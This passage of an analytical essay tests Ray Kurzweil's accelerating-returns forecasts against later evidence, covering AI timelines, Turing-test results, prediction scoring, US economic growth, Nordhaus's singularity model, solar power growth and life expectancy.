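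Nanobots are further behind. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented robots that swim in liquid, carry their own tiny computers and measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. A red blood cell is about 8 micrometres across. At the essay's rate of shrinkage, 5.6-fold in each dimension per decade, such a robot would need about two more decades to fit into a capillary. It would also have to navigate there, scan neurons and transmit the results without harming the patient.

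### The 2029 date

The essay gives no year for human-level AI. Kurzweil's 2029 date goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in 2002 he backed it in a $20,000 public bet with Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing can't reliably tell it from a person. He repeated the date in his 2005 book. He didn't calculate it from an equation, but it allows some years for software development after around 2020, when he forecast that desktop computers would have the hardware to match one brain.

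Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews.

In science and engineering, AI now does work that a conversation could not test. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Performance is still uneven. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported a best result of 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes to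 software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them.

Some forecasters now expect human-level AI before 2029. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project moved its forecasts slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

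Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This speedup closely resembles the feedback from better tools that Kurzweil described, but it applies to research as a whole and does not depend on what $1,000 of hardware can do.

The forecast that total machine thinking would overtake total human thinking is easier to check. Kurzweil put the human total at 10²⁶ calculations per second. Based on Epoch AI's figures for spending and price-performance, the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 can together perform roughly 5 × 10²² eight-bit operations per second, about 1/2,000 of the human total. Other computers add far too little to make up the difference. If the machine total keeps growing 2.8- to 3.8-fold a year, it will reach 10²⁶ between about 2031 and 2033. With the lower brain estimate from Kurzweil's 2024 book, it would pass the human total in about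 2028.

### Does a good date vindicate the method?

Kurzweil deserves credit for the date. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by about 2061. Seventeen years before the survey, Kurzweil had predicted a date three decades earlier than that.

Kurzweil's method has held up less well than his date. By 2025, 1,000 dollars bought about one-sixtieth of the computing power that his curve predicted. If human-level ability depended on that curve, as he thought, it should now be about a decade late. His date survived because AI companies spent vastly more on computing, which he had not modelled, and because the techniques worked without cheap, widely available brain-scale hardware.

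Kurzweil's equations don't connect calculations per second to ability. The best-known connection came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it. With their exponent of about 0.05, ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11 per cent. This relationship depends on total training computation, whereas Kurzweil forecast the speed of a machine at a given price.

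Converting training compute into years of human thinking can't support a date for machine intelligence, because the result depends too much on which of Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing speed is used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. That equals some 33 years of one person's thinking at Kurzweil's 2001 figure for the brain, but more than 6,000 years at his 2024 figure.

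### Scoring the dated predictions

A single correct date could be luck, so a longer list of predictions is more informative. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 based on the same law. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers, one of whom rated the whole list, scored them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia gave harsher ratings. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement.

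| Scorer | Year predicted | Correct or mostly correct | Partly correct or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and carried phones in their pockets. He counted "most portable computers will not have keyboards" as correct by including cameras and music players. He also allowed himself a few years' leeway, arguing that the book made its predictions by decade.

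The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Armstrong's list separated the statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel from the statement that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction was counted as half right. Scorers who require every part of a prediction to be true get much lower figures. The software engineer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list that an article had cited to support the 86 per cent claim, and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

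Volunteers may also have missed products that existed but were rare, which could explain some disagreements but hardly a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The criticism of his self-assessment is better supported than the rating of his forecasting, because nobody has established how many such predictions an informed person in 1999 would have got right.

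In the essay, Kurzweil predicted full-immersion visual and auditory virtual reality by 2010, with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina and computers disappearing as distinct objects. In 2010 he defended a milder prediction from the 1999 book, that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, by citing products from Microvision and NEC and military use. Those displays existed, but they did not provide full immersion, and computers had not disappeared. Virtual reality predictions also did badly in the 2019 exercise, where all five statements that every volunteer rated false concerned virtual touch or lifelike projections of other people.

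A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. This fits poorly with the law, because most of its data and all of its equations concern hardware. Kurzweil worked for decades on software that recognises speech and text, and Luu found that forecasters with better records tended to have deep knowledge of the field they were predicting.

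## Has the acceleration reached energy, health and the economy?

Growth in the US economy has not accelerated since 2001. On Kurzweil's forecast it would now be about 21 per cent a year, but it has averaged a little over 2 per cent. Solar power has grown almost as fast as he later predicted, though it needed to grow more than he thought. He expected life expectancy to rise by more than a year every year, but it rises by weeks or months.

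### The economic forecasts

Kurzweil wrote the part of the essay about the economy as the dot-com boom was ending, under a heading that denied the boom had been a bubble. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and the underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade. He also calculated that share prices would triple if investors understood his law. He thought investors would gradually accept it over several years, and that share prices would rise as they did.

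The growth forecast is the easiest to check. The essay gives 3.5 per cent as the rate that American policymakers considered safe in 2000. Doubling every decade from there gives

growth in year t = 3.5 × 2^((t − 2000)/10) per cent

which is 7 per cent in 2010, 14 per cent in 2020 and 21 per cent in 2026.

| Period | Average yearly growth on the forecast | Actual average US growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–10 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
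| 2011–20 | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2021–24 | 16.7% | 3.6% |

The forecast implies that the economy would be about eight times as large in 2024 as in 2000, after inflation, but it was 1.65 times as large. The last figure in the table also makes recent growth look stronger than it was, because it includes the rebound from the pandemic. Growth from 2019 to 2024 averaged 2.4 per cent. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Axios (November 2026) reported the government's latest estimate. That annual rate of 4.3 per cent is about a fifth of the forecast rate.

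The forecast did not fit the past either. Kurzweil wrote that the growth rate would "continue" to double every decade, but halving 3.5 per cent for each decade back to 1950 gives about 0.1 per cent. The US economy actually grew by around 4 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), applies an easier test, whether growth exceeded 3.5 per cent. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021. Kurzweil could answer that he had said only what the economy was capable of and had blamed high interest rates for holding it back. But the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5 to 1.75 per cent during 2001 and held it near zero from the end of 2008 to 2015, and growth stayed low. FAI adds that later reprints of the essay omit the 3.5 per cent passage,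 though the copy in Kurzweil's archive still has it.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, supported Kurzweil's argument for a few years. The essay reports growth of 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and 2.4 per cent after that, and emphasises a single quarter at 5.3 per cent. Productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007, but then by only 1.5 per cent a year until 2019. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) put growth over the latest year at almost exactly the average since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes.

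A recession began in March 2001, the month the essay appeared, and was indeed shallow and short. The next one lasted 18 months, from December 2007 to June 2009, and was the worst since the 1930s. The pandemic recession of 2020 was the shortest on record, at two months, but output fell further than in any other recession since the Second World War.

Share prices eventually tripled, before adjusting for inflation. The S&P 500 stood near 1,260 when the essay came out, fell another 38 per cent by October 2002, and first reached three times its starting level in January 2021. It is also unclear how Kurzweil arrived at a tripling. In the standard formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of dividends. If the growth rate doubled every decade, it would eventually exceed any fixed discount rate, and the formula would no longer give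 a meaningful price. Investors who expected to become that rich would also demand higher interest rates, which push share prices down.

### Does official output miss the gains?

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil concedes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He argues, in a passage quoted by FAI, that official output leaves out the value of free digital goods. The computer he used as a student cost 3.1 million dollars in 1963 and added that much to measured output, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars. He also values the time Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage and gets more than 1 trillion dollars a year, compared with 36 billion in advertising revenue.

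Output figures miss a good deal of the value people get from technology, but far too little to make the growth forecast correct. To match the forecast in 2019, the US economy would have had to be about 2.7 times its official size, so the official figures would have to be missing about $36 trillion. Kurzweil's method gives about $1 trillion. Even that is generous, because using Facebook takes time, and people used to spend some of that time watching television, which was also free to viewers.

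Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if it is growing fast. Kurzweil argued that official statistics overstated inflation by at least one percentage point a year because they missed improvements in quality. Adding one point to every year's growth gives a rate of about 3.1 per cent since 2000, which is still below 3.5 per cent and still flat.

The explanation also doesn't solve the problem of funding pensions, which Kurzweil wanted growth to do. He ridiculed forecasts of the US pension system for assuming, by his account, growth of only 3.5 per cent a year for fifty years, but the economy has grown more slowly than that. FAI points out that the enjoyment people get from free apps won't pay for pensions, because governments can't tax it.

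### Why cheap computing need not speed up the economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin had a better explanation two decades earlier. Writing as John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he argued that the effect of cheaper computing depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and a growing share of the economy improves as fast as computers do. If it is below one, they spend less, and computing becomes almost free but has little effect on growth.

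Suppose computing makes up 5 per cent of spending and improves by 40 per cent a year, while everything else improves by 1 per cent. Overall growth is then roughly

0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95 per cent

If computers keep improving at the same rate, growth drops to about 1.4 per cent when computing's share falls to 1 per cent and reaches nearly 13 per cent when the share rises to 30 per cent. Steady growth of around 3 per cent requires an elasticity very close to one, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge.

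He guessed in 2005 that the elasticity was slightly above one. He also suggested that it might stay near one because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy takes several times as much computation as the last. Similarly, the prediction error of language models falls only slowly as training computation grows.

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin gave an example of uneven progress from his own experience. Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited, while anyone could download shelves of books in minutes. A reader objected that publishing rights had caused the delay, not transport. That is a fair correction, but publishing rights are another bottleneck that faster computers do not remove.

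Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle putting superhuman AI twenty years away. That date looks hard to defend after this year's results in mathematics, but the elasticity argument does not depend on it. In a second repost that November, he asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, leave others largely unchanged and lose investors most of their money, though he said nobody could be sure.

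The chip figures seem to point the other way, but they don't directly measure the elasticity Quiggin cares about, which is that of the final customers. From 2023 to 2025, spending on AI chips rose much faster than the computing power each dollar bought, which looks like an elasticity of about four. Part of that rise came from AI becoming much more useful, which would have raised demand even at constant prices, and part came from companies buying chips for customers they expected to have later.

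### Nordhaus's model and six tests

William Nordhaus, whose data on computing costs appeared earlier, turned the same idea into a growth model. He circulated it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), revised it in 2017 and published it in 2021.

Nordhaus argues that if consumers shift their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper, overall growth rises towards the growth rate of the industries producing them, but no further. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, he found that the categories whose prices fell fastest instead lost a slight share of spending, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

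Production can do something more dramatic, because machines help to make more machines. In Nordhaus's model, output Y depends on labour L and on capital K, which he treats as information capital such as computers and software. A is the productivity of that capital, so the effective amount of it is A·K. The growth rate of output is

g(Y) = α·(g(A) + g(K)) + (1 − α)·n

where n is the growth rate of labour and α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. A fixed fraction of output becomes new capital.

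Everything then depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Below one, labour is the bottleneck. The capital share falls towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce, however good computers get. At exactly one, growth settles at a constant rate. Above one, the capital share rises towards 100 per cent and output becomes proportional to A·K. If A grows at a constant rate h, output then grows at

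g(Y) = h + s·c·e^(ht) − δ

where s is the fraction of output saved, δ the rate at which capital wears out and c a constant. This is double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's feedback model. His doubling of the growth rate every decade would need an h of only about 7 per cent a year. But the pattern takes hold only when capital earns nearly all income, and in the United States it earned around 40 per cent in the mid-2010s.

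In a simulation with constant labour, h at 10 per cent and an elasticity of 1.25, growth looks ordinary for decades but becomes extremely high after about seventy years. Wages also soar, because output grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. Nordhaus then looked for six signs that the US economy was on this path. The table compares his results with the July 2026 reading from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows three of the six.

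| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous, about one | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative, peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital share is rising | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative, slowly falling | Not tracked |
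| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss large productivity gains | Negative | Not tracked |

For the last test, Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, industries that use them would appear to produce more and more from the same measured inputs. He found no broad sign of this, which is further evidence against Kurzweil's explanation.

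Nordhaus concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, was not near. His tests support that conclusion less firmly than the number of negative results suggests. In his own simulation, growth takes off late, so productivity growth would not be expected to rise in the early decades whether or not a singularity was coming. The shares should move first, and the two tests of them were positive. His estimates of a century or more assume that these shares keep changing at their past pace, although the main feature of his model is that change speeds up.

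The elasticity is the most important of the six and the hardest to estimate. The Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* puts the best estimates below one, which would rule out the takeoff, but Nordhaus's 2017 revision could not distinguish it from one. Past estimates may also be a poor guide, because they are based on machines that could do only some of workers' tasks.

Other models produce explosive growth through different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital becomes more productive as the economy generates more data, whereas Nordhaus assumes that it improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output is A·K, where K is capital and A is its productivity, and A rises even weakly with output, then capital's growth rate increases as capital accumulates. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Kurzweil's model when p exceeds 1.

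*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. US growth reaches 15 per cent in that scenario while labour still receives 45 per cent of income, so growth can be this fast without capital receiving Nordhaus's 80 per cent share. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Kurzweil's rule gives 28 per cent growth for 2030, nearly twice the rate in the extreme scenario.

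### The signs in 2026

In July 2026, the Stanford tracker rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Its summary reported "no decisive evidence". Growth in output and in both measures of productivity was rated neutral. Real interest rates gave mild evidence, as did information equipment's share of all equipment, although that share had only recovered to its level of the early 2000s.

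The two strong ratings, for the capital share and for the share of software and research in business assets, need some care. Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates each indicator's trend up to 2019, freezes it at its 2010 level, and measures how unusual the latest values are against that. Any indicator that has risen steadily for decades will eventually rate as strong evidence, and Stanford describes both of these as continuing their historical trends. Still, six of the twelve indicators rated as mild or strong, while about two or three would have done so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. The indicators overlap, so this is suggestive at most.

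The capital share has probably risen further. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US domestic income in the third quarter. Their share for the whole year is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929. The rest of domestic income is not exactly the capital share, because it includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as profits.

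Energy use is a separate check on acceleration, because an economy growing at 20 per cent a year would probably need far more energy even if computers became much more efficient. Total US energy use grew at near its historical average rate in July. Electricity generation grew slightly faster than usual, which Stanford counts as mild evidence of acceleration.

### Solar power

The essay makes no forecast about solar power, but in 2008 Kurzweil said that solar use was doubling every two years and would meet all the world's energy needs within twenty years. In 2011 he counted eight doublings still to go, which would take until 2027.

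Kurzweil was nearly right about how fast solar power would grow. The world's solar panels generated about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2008 and 2,130 in 2024, a doubling every 2.2 years. Growth has slowed to a doubling about every three years since 2016, but few people in 2008 expected solar power to grow anywhere near this much.

Kurzweil's bigger mistake was his starting point. Solar supplied about 65 terawatt-hours in 2011, and eight doublings would bring that to less than 17,000. That was about three-quarters of the world's electricity at the time, but only around a sixth of the energy people used. Most of that energy came from burning fuel directly in vehicles, furnaces and boilers. Kurzweil seems to have measured solar against electricity but drawn a conclusion about all energy.

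The think tank Ember, in *Global Electricity Mid-Year Insights* (2025), put solar at 8.8 per cent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2025. Solar's share of all energy in 2024 was between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on how one counts waste heat from power stations. If solar output kept doubling every three years and demand stayed constant, solar could match all electricity use in the mid-2030s and all energy use in the early 2040s. This calculation excludes the cost of storing power for the night and the winter.

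Doyne Farmer and François Lafond show a more careful way to extrapolate in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year it falls by an average amount plus or minus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has an error with variance

σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks piling up. The second comes from having estimated the trend itself from limited data, and it dominates at long range. The pair tested the method on 53 technologies by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting what came next, and the errors were about as large as the theory predicted once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

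Solar panels had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond expected that to continue, but gave about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Prices have since fallen faster than their central forecast. Kurzweil gave no such range for his solar forecast, so a reader could not tell whether missing the date by ten years would count against his method.

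### Life expectancy

Around 2001 Kurzweil expected that within about ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. In the essay itself, he anticipates "radical extensions to human longevity" and centenarians who look and act like 30-year-olds.

American life expectancy at birth rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.7 in 2011, or about two months a year. It then barely moved until 2019, fell to 76.4 in 2021 during the pandemic, and reached a record 79.0 in 2024. The average gain from 2000 to 2024 was about 33 days a year. The world average rose faster, from roughly 66 to 73 years, but much of that came from HIV treatment and fewer deaths among children, gains that can't be repeated indefinitely.

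Over the long run, life expectancy has risen linearly rather than exponentially. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by about three months a year since 1840. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990.

For life expectancy to rise by a year every year, as Kurzweil forecast, medicine would have to cut adult death rates by about 8 per cent annually. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so a cut of that size would give each adult the risk of someone one year younger. US death rates, adjusted for age, fell by about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019.

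In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that in ten years people would start gaining a year or more of life expectancy for each year that passes. In 2026 he gave the date as 2032. AI could speed up medical research a great deal, but statistics for whole populations do not yet show such a change beginning.

Parts of medicine have kept pace with Kurzweil's law. The cost of reading a human genome fell faster than the cost of computing, from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. But Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Cheap sequencing helps researchers find possible treatments, but they still need years of trials to learn whether those treatments keep people alive.
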